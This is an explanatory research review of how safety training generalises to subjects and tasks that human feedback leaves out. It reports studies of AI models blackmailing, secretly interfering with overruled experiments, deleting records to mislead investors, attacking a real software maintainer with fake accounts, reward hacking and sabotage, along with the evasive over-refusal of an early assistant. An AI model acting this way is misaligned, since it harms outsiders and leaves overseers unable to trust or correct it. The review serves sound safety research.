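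Given these correlations, chance can explain less than the algebra allows. The correlations also help developers, who could test for a handful of likely behaviours instead of an unlimited number. But they don't show that labels on other subjects produced the shared tendencies. If overlapping pretraining data produced them, the view that this reply is meant to rebut is right about pretraining.

Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. All of OpenAI's models in the study by Zhang and colleagues refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers judged that this broke OpenAI's rule about presenting perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. A developer who looked only for disagreement between models would have missed the problem.

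Some of the tendencies Wang and colleagues found also resemble the annotators' reasons for avoiding material. The models tended not to choose obscene questions, requests for ethical judgements, or questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The researchers argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, whose causes remain unknown. If models have learned people's reluctance along with their values, they could behave quite predictably in a labelling gap and still give users evasive or careless answers.

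## What models do where labels are missing: the experiments

To test the two views directly, researchers could leave one subject out of the human feedback, train a model on the rest, and measure how it behaves on the missing subject. If models extend the values they learn from feedback, the model should behave almost as well on that subject as one trained on all the feedback. If its behavior there depends on pretraining and chance, it should behave much like a model trained without feedback, and the result should change with a different pretrained model or random seed.

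Suppose a model with no safety training refuses 10% of harmful requests about some subject. It refuses 90% after training on all subjects, and 70% after training on all subjects except that one. The share of the improvement that carried over is

(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75

A share near 1 would favour generalisation, and a share near 0 would favour pretraining and chance.

Leaving a subject out is hard because harmful requests overlap. A request for help stalking a former partner, for example, concerns both privacy and violence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes one way to separate such categories. The researchers had a model tag each request with every category it fitted, kept those that belonged to one category and not the other, and checked the result by hand. They then used requests from one category to remove some of a model's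 weights, and tested the model on the other category. They conclude that different types of harm share a mechanism. But they changed the weights directly, without human feedback, so their experiment shows at most that what a model learns about one harm could affect how it handles others.

Researchers seldom hold out subjects that people avoid, perhaps partly because someone would have to judge the model's replies on those subjects to measure the result. Most studies hold out something more convenient, such as a public benchmark, a language or a type of task, so they provide only indirect evidence about material that people leave unlabelled because of disgust, danger or the law.

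*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes close to the right design. The researchers trained models that read images to refuse harmful requests, leaving out a different part of the safety data each time. A model trained only on directly harmful requests refused 73.4% of biased requests in a test. A model trained only on biased requests refused 78.5% of directly harmful ones, but just 25.6% of the requests in another test, which none of the training data covered. All three refusal rates were higher than before training.

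Changing the type of task mattered more. Some requests were questions about an image, and others were instructions to locate something in it. Safety training on questions alone barely changed how often the models refused harmful location requests. Training on location requests alone made them refuse more harmful requests of both types, but also more harmless questions. In these models, values extended partly from one subject to another, but they extended between task types only from location requests to questions.

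The breadth of the labelled data also matters. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trained the part of a system that produces refusals on one or both of two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, and tested it on unfamiliar types of request. Training on either benchmark made the model safer than the original, and training on both worked best. SORRY-Bench alone transferred better than TrustLLM alone, probably because it covers a wider variety of harmful requests. This is evidence that models can generalise to unfamiliar requests, but it also suggests that they do so less well when the feedback has many gaps.

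### An assistant that learnt to evade

Anthropic's early assistants became evasive, and the company attributed this partly to how it designed its labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that many versions gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

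Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, as in the red-teaming project that Anthropic published the same year. The conversation then continued from that reply, so after the first exchange the data seldom contained a good answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator" and explain why a request was harmful, perhaps talking the user out of it. But a bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score highly on harmlessness, and it was easier to learn.

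This labelling gap was in a kind of reply rather than a subject. The workers had written plenty of racist and violent requests, but their labels gave the model little guidance on how to answer them well.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains more bluntly that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The two explanations are compatible, because an evasive reply wins when a worker marks the offensive reply it is compared with as more harmful. The later paper adds that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

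The obvious remedy is to have workers choose the best reply, as Bai and colleagues hoped to do. In early trials, however, workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused when picking the least harmful reply and made mistakes. The team partly fixed the evasiveness by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, so the balance of the training data probably also contributed to it. To separate the causes, the team would have had to train two assistants on the same conversations, with workers picking the best reply for one and the worst for the other.

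Other developers also moved away from blunt refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. These models were more helpful than models trained to refuse, and at least as safe in each of four categories of harm.

Bai and colleagues also ran a hold-out test on their reward models. Those trained only on helpfulness labels did significantly worse than chance at predicting which reply workers considered less harmful. The more helpful answer to a request for burglary tips is usually the more harmful one, so models that extended the value they had learnt to harmful requests tended to favour the wrong reply.

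RLHF apparently did little to change the large models' associations between occupations and gender, which remained very similar to those of the underlying language models. This result also fits the pretraining view.

The assistant's evasiveness is hard to explain as a return to pretraining, since a pretrained model does not recommend therapy to everyone who complains. The assistant had generalised much too broadly from its labels. The case moderately supports the claim that labels can fail to determine which value a model learns, but gives little support to the claim that pretraining then determines it.

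### An audit of the same dataset

Anthropic released this data as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and developers have since used it to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined the dataset's contents in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, then trained models on it to see what the models would learn.

The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data and has almost no topics in common with the harmless part. Its conversations are about cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmless part contain slurs and talk of crime. The words "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless part. A model trained on this data would therefore get most of its examples about some groups from conversations where somebody was trying to provoke the AI.

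The researchers sorted the red teamers' requests into ten clusters, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. None was about self-harm or child abuse, although with only ten clusters, small numbers of such requests could have been hidden inside larger groups. One cluster contained irrelevant requests, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. The requests ranged in severity from a joke about alphabet soup to bestiality, and the dataset has no label to distinguish them.

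To find out what workers had preferred, the researchers read 4,200 of the 42,000 winning replies in the harmless part:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the assistant misunderstood, repeated the request or produced nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and won only because the alternative was worse.

If the sample is typical, the winning reply was worth imitating in about 5,000 of the 42,000 comparisons. Only one researcher judged each conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an error of a few points would not change the overall conclusion.

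Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small models that had received no extensive safety training. They used either the helpful part of the data alone, the full dataset, or a filtered version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. The table gives the percentage of safe requests refused, then the percentage of unsafe ones.

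| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

Models trained only on helpful conversations refused almost nothing, so they had not learned from those conversations when to decline. Models trained on the full dataset did learn to refuse, but some of their apparent refusals were probably confusion, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question. Those apologies resemble the unhelpful replies that workers had preferred.

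Refusal rates also differed between groups. The researchers substituted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts when they mentioned African Americans and 88% when they mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

Removing the identity terms from training reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. This suggests that the models had learnt to associate some groups with harm. But filtering also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe requests, so part of the change came from the models becoming less cautious in general. On XSTest as a whole, filtering reduced mistaken refusals in GPT-2 and OPT but not in Pythia.

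The audit strongly supports the claim that a model can fit its labels with a rule that nobody intended, as in the example of rudeness and danger. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the researchers chose old, small ones so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. Given the same labels, a larger model might distinguish a group's name from an insult.

### Labels in English, users in other languages

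Languages offer a natural test, because developers collect far more feedback in some than in others. The best evidence that values learned in one language can carry over to others comes from *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), in which Li, Yong and Bach trained multilingual models on preference data in English only. In one of them, mGPT, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. They found similar effects in other model families.

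Avoiding toxic words is simpler than deciding which requests to refuse, and Li, Yong and Bach note that earlier studies found limited transfer on other safety tasks. In Gaikwad's test of machine-translated requests, a small Llama model gave unsafe replies only outside English, which fits that pattern. Gaikwad did not control the training data, so a shortage of safety labels is only one possible explanation. The model may have understood Yoruba too poorly to recognise a harmful request, or the translations may have been bad.

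The ratio of safety data to pretraining data may matter more than the amount of safety data alone. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tested older models in English, Welsh and Tamil. In one multimodal test, a Claude Sonnet model refused about 69% of safe inputs. The researchers suggest that such mistaken refusals are worst where safety examples are common compared with ordinary ones, as is probably the case for coded messages. By the same reasoning, models would be more likely to answer harmful requests in a widely written language with few safety labels. Outsiders cannot check this explanation without access to the training data.

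On balance, the language results suggest that models generalise. Even in Gaikwad's test, the model gave a safe reply to more than 90% of the translated requests. But developers can't assume that the errors are spread evenly, and people who use the model in Yoruba or Tagalog may have no other safeguard.

### From chat to agents

Anthropic blames the blackmail by its Claude 4 models mainly on safety feedback that came almost entirely from chat. Its researchers also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but rejected this explanation because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a run without their new methods.

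Other results support their view that the models fell back on pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it no longer connected the situation with the character that safety training had shaped. After the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This material replaced some of the influence of the many stories in ordinary pretraining data that portray AI as dangerous.

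The researchers also added descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them, yet misconduct in the agent tests fell substantially. This suggests that the concept of harm had not been guiding the model in every setting, since irrelevant tools should then have made little difference. But the team also varied the background instructions, so the tools may not explain the whole improvement.

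Chat training could still improve how models behaved as agents when its content was good enough. Anthropic's training on advice about ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct as much as the best training on scenarios like the test, so by the formula above all of the improvement carried over. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misconduct in those scenarios but not in a broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

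Anthropic's work is good evidence both that models can fall back on pretraining when feedback leaves out a whole type of task and that better feedback on other tasks can prevent this. It doesn't show what happens when people avoid a subject out of disgust. The safety data left out agents with tools because they were less common when Anthropic designed it, not because annotators were disgusted by them.

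A follow-up found new failures in later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a scenario where an AI research agent objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

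Individual models were inconsistent too. In another scenario, a company founder wants help keeping investors from learning about a $35,000 payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped mislead the investors and deleted the record of the payment. In a second, it refused to send them a misleading notice, and in a third, it helped at first but later warned them without telling the founder.

These differences are only weak evidence that feedback had not settled how an agent should respond to wrongdoing by its own user. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so another model's low rate may mean only that they hadn't found its weakness. The model that played the other characters also behaved differently from run to run.

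### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

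In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and added to its summary up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

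With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. An explicit ban, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", reduced this to three runs in 25.

Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

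To generalise, a model must have the right concept and act on it. Mythos 5 could apply the concept of harm when answering questions but not when pursuing a difficult goal. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, because they lacked detailed information about the training.

A labelling gap is therefore a possible but unproven cause. The researchers also propose that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported continuing the attack.

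Anthropic had looked for the source of similar reasoning after a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Its September 2026 assessment found no single root cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which is evidence that training did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. That result is consistent with a labelling gap, but extra exercises could also help if the problem had another cause.

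Later models did better on a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

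The incident modestly supports the view that feedback has mainly local effects. It is strong evidence that a model's answers about right and wrong poorly predict how it acts as an agent, so a developer who tests values only by asking questions can miss a gap.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments show that training a model on a narrow set of examples can change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. None of the examples discussed ethics. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

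The model sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers to the selected questions.

In two control experiments, models did not become misaligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. The misaligned model seems to have learnt something broader from examples of an assistant that put an unsuspecting user at risk.

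Researchers later found the effect with other kinds of training data and in smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

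These results are strong evidence that training on one kind of task can change a model's behavior on others. They are less reassuring about missing labels, because bad lessons can spread as well as good ones. If annotators approve insecure code because checking it is tedious, their carelessness could also affect how the model behaves outside coding. The danger from ordinary carelessness is probably smaller than in the experiment, where every example was bad. Even there, most of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions remained acceptable.

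Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding environments from the company's production training. The model learnt to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. After standard RLHF safety training with chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training was effective.

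This comes close to the hold-out design, since the safety feedback covered chat but not agent tasks. The good behaviour largely failed to extend to agent tasks, which clearly favours the local view for the boundary between the two. But the remaining misconduct came from earlier training on cheating, not from pretraining or chance.

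## Who should supply the missing judgements: machines or protected people

Safety training doesn't reliably carry over to subjects and tasks it left out, so developers need judgements on at least some of the material that annotators avoid. Language models are an obvious source, because they can grade thousands of descriptions of torture without the poor sleep and intrusive thoughts that some moderators report. Developers can also choose which subjects the models grade, so that self-harm receives as many judgements as insults.

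Machine judges help most when people avoid labelling material because it is disgusting or tedious. They help less when the obstacle is legal, because generating and storing an image of child abuse is just as illegal if only a machine looks at it. With weapons advice, machine judges mean that fewer people see dangerous answers, but the developer still needs a qualified person to check the machine's judgements.

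### Turning written principles into a reward

Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic published in 2022, replaced human judgements of harm with a model's judgements. Anthropic began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but had not taught to refuse harmful requests, and with 16 written principles. The method then had six steps:

1. The model answered prompts that tried to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had produced another 140,335 from examples.
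2. The researchers showed the model its own reply with a randomly chosen principle and asked it to criticise the reply.
3. The model rewrote the reply to fix the faults it had found. The researchers repeated the criticism and revision several times for each prompt.
4. They trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and another model chose the better reply in each pair according to a randomly chosen principle.
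6. The researchers trained a reward model on these machine choices about harm and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

In step 5, the judging model's choices were recorded as probabilities. If the model gave "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the label for A was 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. A near tie therefore had less influence than a clear win, whereas an annotator's forced choice counts fully even if the annotator has no preference. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

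Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, and it was much less evasive. But with too much training it became harsh, or added stock reassurances to most of its replies to harmful prompts, which shows that machine judges can reward superficial features too.

People still influenced which subjects the method covered. They wrote the principles and the original prompts, and the machine-written prompts started from examples. If red teamers had avoided a subject, it could easily have been missing from both sets of prompts, and the judging model would have had nothing on it to compare.

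OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, break a judgement into smaller questions. OpenAI's staff decided which kind of reply each type of request deserved, such as a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a full answer. They then wrote short statements about replies, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a given reply, and the reward was

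total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is one of those probabilities and each w is a weight. The team fitted the weights to artificial comparisons so that good replies scored above flawed ones. If an apology has a weight of 1 and a judgemental tone has a weight of −2, a polite refusal with a 0.9 probability of containing an apology and a 0.1 probability of sounding judgemental gains 0.7 points. A refusal that lectures the user, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, loses 0.7 points.

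OpenAI wanted a method easier to correct than human feedback. When it collected labels on requests about self-harm, some annotators had favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Fixing such a mistake in human data can mean paying for new labels, but with rule-based rewards the team can change a statement and refit the weights. On a measure that combined safety with avoiding over-refusal, a model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. People still wrote the statements and labelled a small set of replies to adjust the grader.

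OpenAI has since trained models to apply a whole written policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, learnt from policy-labelling tasks that rewarded consistent judgements. OpenAI can update its policies faster with this tool than by retraining a classifier. It also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that other developers can run with their own policies. Both companies still use human judgement, and Anthropic has crowdworkers choose between replies and test for safety.

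### Errors, refusals and shared blind spots

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* measures how well such judges match existing labels. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the judge flags. If precision and recall were equal here, each model would miss about 17 of every 100 harmful texts, and about 17 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

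On ToxicChat, a set of prompts users sent to a chatbot, the larger version scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%, so using a bigger model didn't help. GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 79.8% on the first dataset and 81.0% on the second. Some of these errors may be faults in the reference labels, since people also disagree about harm.

The report also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This limits the case for machine judges, because a developer may not have that many good labels on the subjects people avoid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) also warns that the automated labels used in safety tests of its image generator may be wrong.

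Developers seldom publish how often AI judges refuse to give a verdict, but related evidence suggests that refusals could be a problem. Safety measures blocked many of the scenarios about biological and chemical risks that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tried to generate for their study of model specifications. Models may refuse less often when asked to classify a threat than when asked to write one.

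A developer can use a judge that has never learnt to refuse, much as Anthropic did for the criticism and revision steps of Constitutional AI. Outside researchers who rely on commercial models usually can't, so how they handle refusals matters as much as how many there are. Suppose an AI judge is asked to grade 100 severe replies and refuses 30. If the software drops those 30, the dataset has the same kind of gap as when people skip items. If it records them as "safe" instead, 30 severe replies become examples of good behaviour.

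AI judges may also share the faults of the models they train. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some leanings from the pretrained models they are built on, and a judge built on a similar model could do the same. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful replies, all three will miss only 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same replies.

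To find a shared blind spot, people have to check replies that the machines passed. Suppose an AI judge grades 100,000 replies and flags 1,000. Reviewing only those 1,000 would reveal false alarms but no missed harms. If people also read a random 500 of the 99,000 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the rate of missed harms below about 0.6%, which could still be nearly 600 replies.

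Those checks also need to be independent of the machine. A reviewer who sees the AI judge's verdict first may adopt it and repeat any errors in it. Annotators in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues often adopted the AI's verdict.

### What people contribute

Some judgements depend on knowledge that a developer may not have written down. Pendse and colleagues argue that good red teaming depends on testers' experiences, expertise and identities. Someone who has been stalked, for example, may see how an abuser could use an apparently harmless answer about phone settings. The argument is strongest for harms that are new to the developer. Once someone who has experienced a harm has explained the danger, a machine may be able to find similar cases, which could spare that person from reading thousands of examples.

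People also have a claim to decide what a model should treat as wrong. In *Evaluation without Generation*, a paper on detecting image models specialised for abuse, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) warn that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. A machine can apply a standard consistently, but that doesn't show the standard is right.

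The public can help draw that line without seeing anything upsetting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. However, a vote on general principles leaves many hard cases undecided.

Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. A named reviewer can explain a decision, hear an appeal and face consequences for negligence. This argument supports human control over important decisions more than it supports human labelling of every item. It is weak if the person responsible is an anonymous contractor with two minutes per passage and no power to change the policy.

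### Protecting the people who judge

Pendse and colleagues treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue for which employers are responsible. They describe red teaming as "interactional labor" because testers help to create the harmful material as well as read it. They cite research showing that US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. The comparison is loose, since red teamers hurt nobody, but it suggests that protections for people who only view harmful material may not be enough for red teamers.

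The paper looks for protections in four professions that resemble parts of the work:

- actors, who play people unlike themselves, as red teamers do when they imitate an attacker;
- mental health professionals, who have to come to terms with their own part in another person's harm;
- conflict photographers, who document suffering;
- content moderators, who review disturbing material repeatedly.

An actor may use a short routine to leave a role behind after a performance, and a red teamer could do the same after writing as a white supremacist. Pendse and colleagues want organisations to change as well as individuals, but they note that institutions reform slowly and workers need help now. Many moderators and red teamers are not formal employees and may have no mental healthcare through their work. Confidentiality rules can also stop them from talking about what they do. In an account of its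 work with outside red teamers, which the paper cites, OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

Earlier research on working conditions suggests other protections. The link between exposure and poor sleep in AURA is a reason to limit weekly hours and require breaks. Prepared prompts can spare red teamers from inventing every attack. A developer that lets people skip items, as Anthropic did, should also protect their pay when they do.

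Few of these measures have good experimental support. AURA's correlations can't show that shorter shifts would improve sleep, and Anthropic's survey had no comparison group without the right to skip. Research on content moderation has gone further. In 2019 two Google researchers, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, tested showing reviewers images in grey or completely blurred. Grey significantly reduced the images' emotional impact, while complete blurring made the work difficult. Neither technique helps people who have to read or write text.

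A useful trial would randomly assign red teamers to different protections, such as a closing routine or a limit on daily exposure, and measure both their wellbeing and the quality of their work. Both matter to a developer with a labelling gap, because a protection that spares people by letting them skim would hide the gap. A protection that keeps experienced testers in the job could also improve the labels.

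### Correcting for skipped items

Annotators with a real right to refuse will leave items unlabelled. A developer that records every skip can correct for some of the resulting distortion. The standard method is to weight each label by 1 divided by the labelling rate for that kind of item. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, annotators labelled 95% of the mild items and 40% of the severe ones:

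855 × 1/0.95 = 900 mild items

40 × 1/0.40 = 100 severe items

The weights restore the original mix. During training, the developer multiplies the reward model's loss on each comparison by that comparison's weight, so mistakes on severe items count for more.

Weighting makes the results noisier. For estimating an average, a common approximation of the number of equally weighted labels that would carry the same information is

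(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here that is 1,000²/1,197, or about 835, compared with the 895 labels collected. The loss is small, but it grows quickly as labelling rates fall. If annotators labelled only 1% of the items on some subject, each label would have a weight of 100, so one careless click would count 100 times.

Weighting fails when skips depend on something the developer didn't record. In the earlier example, annotators labelled four of the 40 worst items, and weighting raised their count only to ten.

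A small group of protected specialists could correct this error. Of the 60 severe items that annotators skipped, 36 are among the worst. The developer picks 12 of the 60 at random, and the specialists judge all 12. On average, 7.2 of them will be among the worst. Each sampled item stands for five skipped items, so the average estimate is 7.2 × 5, or 36, plus the four that annotators had already labelled, which gives the correct total of 40. A single sample could easily give 34 or 44, but either is much closer to 40 than ten is.

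An AI judge could also give every item a rough severity score before annotators see it, and the developer could then calculate labelling rates separately for each score. Even imperfect scores can improve the weights, but any severity the judge fails to detect will still cause an error.

Weighting also fails when nobody labels any items of a given kind, because each label's weight is 1 divided by the labelling rate, and dividing by zero is undefined. This happens with CSAM, where a legal ban means there are no labels to count more heavily. Prompts that nobody wrote cause a similar problem, and they leave no record of a skip.

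### Testing a model without producing the material

When the law forbids researchers from generating a model's output, they can look for evidence inside the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues did this with LoRAs, small files that adapt an image generator to a subject or style. Offenders use LoRAs to specialise openly available models for CSAM, sometimes to depict a particular child. Sites such as CivitAI host LoRAs for download, and CivitAI's users train hundreds of thousands in a month, far too many for people to test by hand.

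An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. The researchers attached a LoRA to a generator, gave it random noise with no written request, and recorded the activity in some of its internal layers at each step. They never turned the result into a picture. They then averaged the recordings:

Φ = (1/mT) × the sum of H(j, t) over all inputs j and steps t

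Here m is the number of random inputs, T is the number of steps, and H(j, t) is the internal activity for input j at step t. Φ is a list of numbers describing how the adapted generator behaves on average. A simple classifier learns which patterns indicate harmful training from the Φ values of known LoRAs. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the method Gaussian probing because they draw the random inputs from a Gaussian distribution.

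They first tested it on legal material. For each of three base models, they trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings at random. Gaussian probing separated the two groups well, even on datasets the classifier had not been trained on. A simpler method that used the LoRAs' raw weights sometimes did better, but partly because it recognised individual datasets.

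That made the simpler method easier to evade. On about 1,000 LoRAs from CivitAI, the two methods performed about equally well until the researchers rescaled the weights, a change an uploader could make to disguise a file. Performance here is the chance that a method scores a random pornographic LoRA above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. After rescaling, it fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for the raw weights and rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943, for Gaussian probing.

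In the CSAM test, organisations with legal authority kept control of the CSAM LoRAs, and the researchers never possessed them. The test used 18 of these for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, alongside about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic LoRAs from CivitAI. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM LoRA. False alarms were most common on FLUX.1-dev, where it wrongly flagged 4.21% of the ordinary LoRAs. It also flagged 1.90% of the pornographic ones, though some of those could have been trained on abuse images.

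The samples are small, so the true miss rate could still be about 15% after no misses among 18 LoRAs, and about 4% after none among 74. False alarms could also overwhelm a hosting site. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were CSAM LoRAs and the method flagged 4.21% of the rest, the site would have about 4,200 false alarms, and only one flag in 43 would be correct. A moderator couldn't settle the doubtful cases by generating an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable, not as proof of near-perfect detection in practice.

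The method tests for direct training on abuse images. It doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise when a user combines several LoRAs or merges models, and it hasn't been shown to work on a base model that can combine learned concepts of children and adult nudity. Disguises other than rescaling might also defeat it. The researchers chose not to search for the most revealing inputs because the search could produce inputs that generate CSAM and might count as intent to generate it.

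The method still depends on human judgement, since somebody had to establish which LoRAs were specialised for CSAM before the classifier could learn from them. But each label applies to a single file rather than to thousands of images.

### Reading the weights alone

In July 2026 researchers at AISI published a method that doesn't run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, start from a simplified account of how a LoRA changes one layer of a generator:

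ΔW = γ × w × aᵀ

Here a is the pattern in the input that triggers the change, w is what the LoRA adds to the generator's internal activity in response, and γ is the strength of the change. Standard linear algebra recovers the direction of w from ΔW. An uploader who multiplies the weights by four changes γ but not that direction. Real LoRAs are more complicated, so the method takes the strongest such direction from each of several layers and gives these directions to a classifier.

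Africa and colleagues trained the classifier only on harmless LoRAs, using the apparent age of the people pictured as a stand-in for the child-related part of CSAM. On 300 LoRAs trained on adult, youth or child faces, it scored 0.993 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.967 for their version of Gaussian probing. On a wider set of 957 LoRAs that included birds, scenes and textures, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two methods gave a score of at least 0.993.

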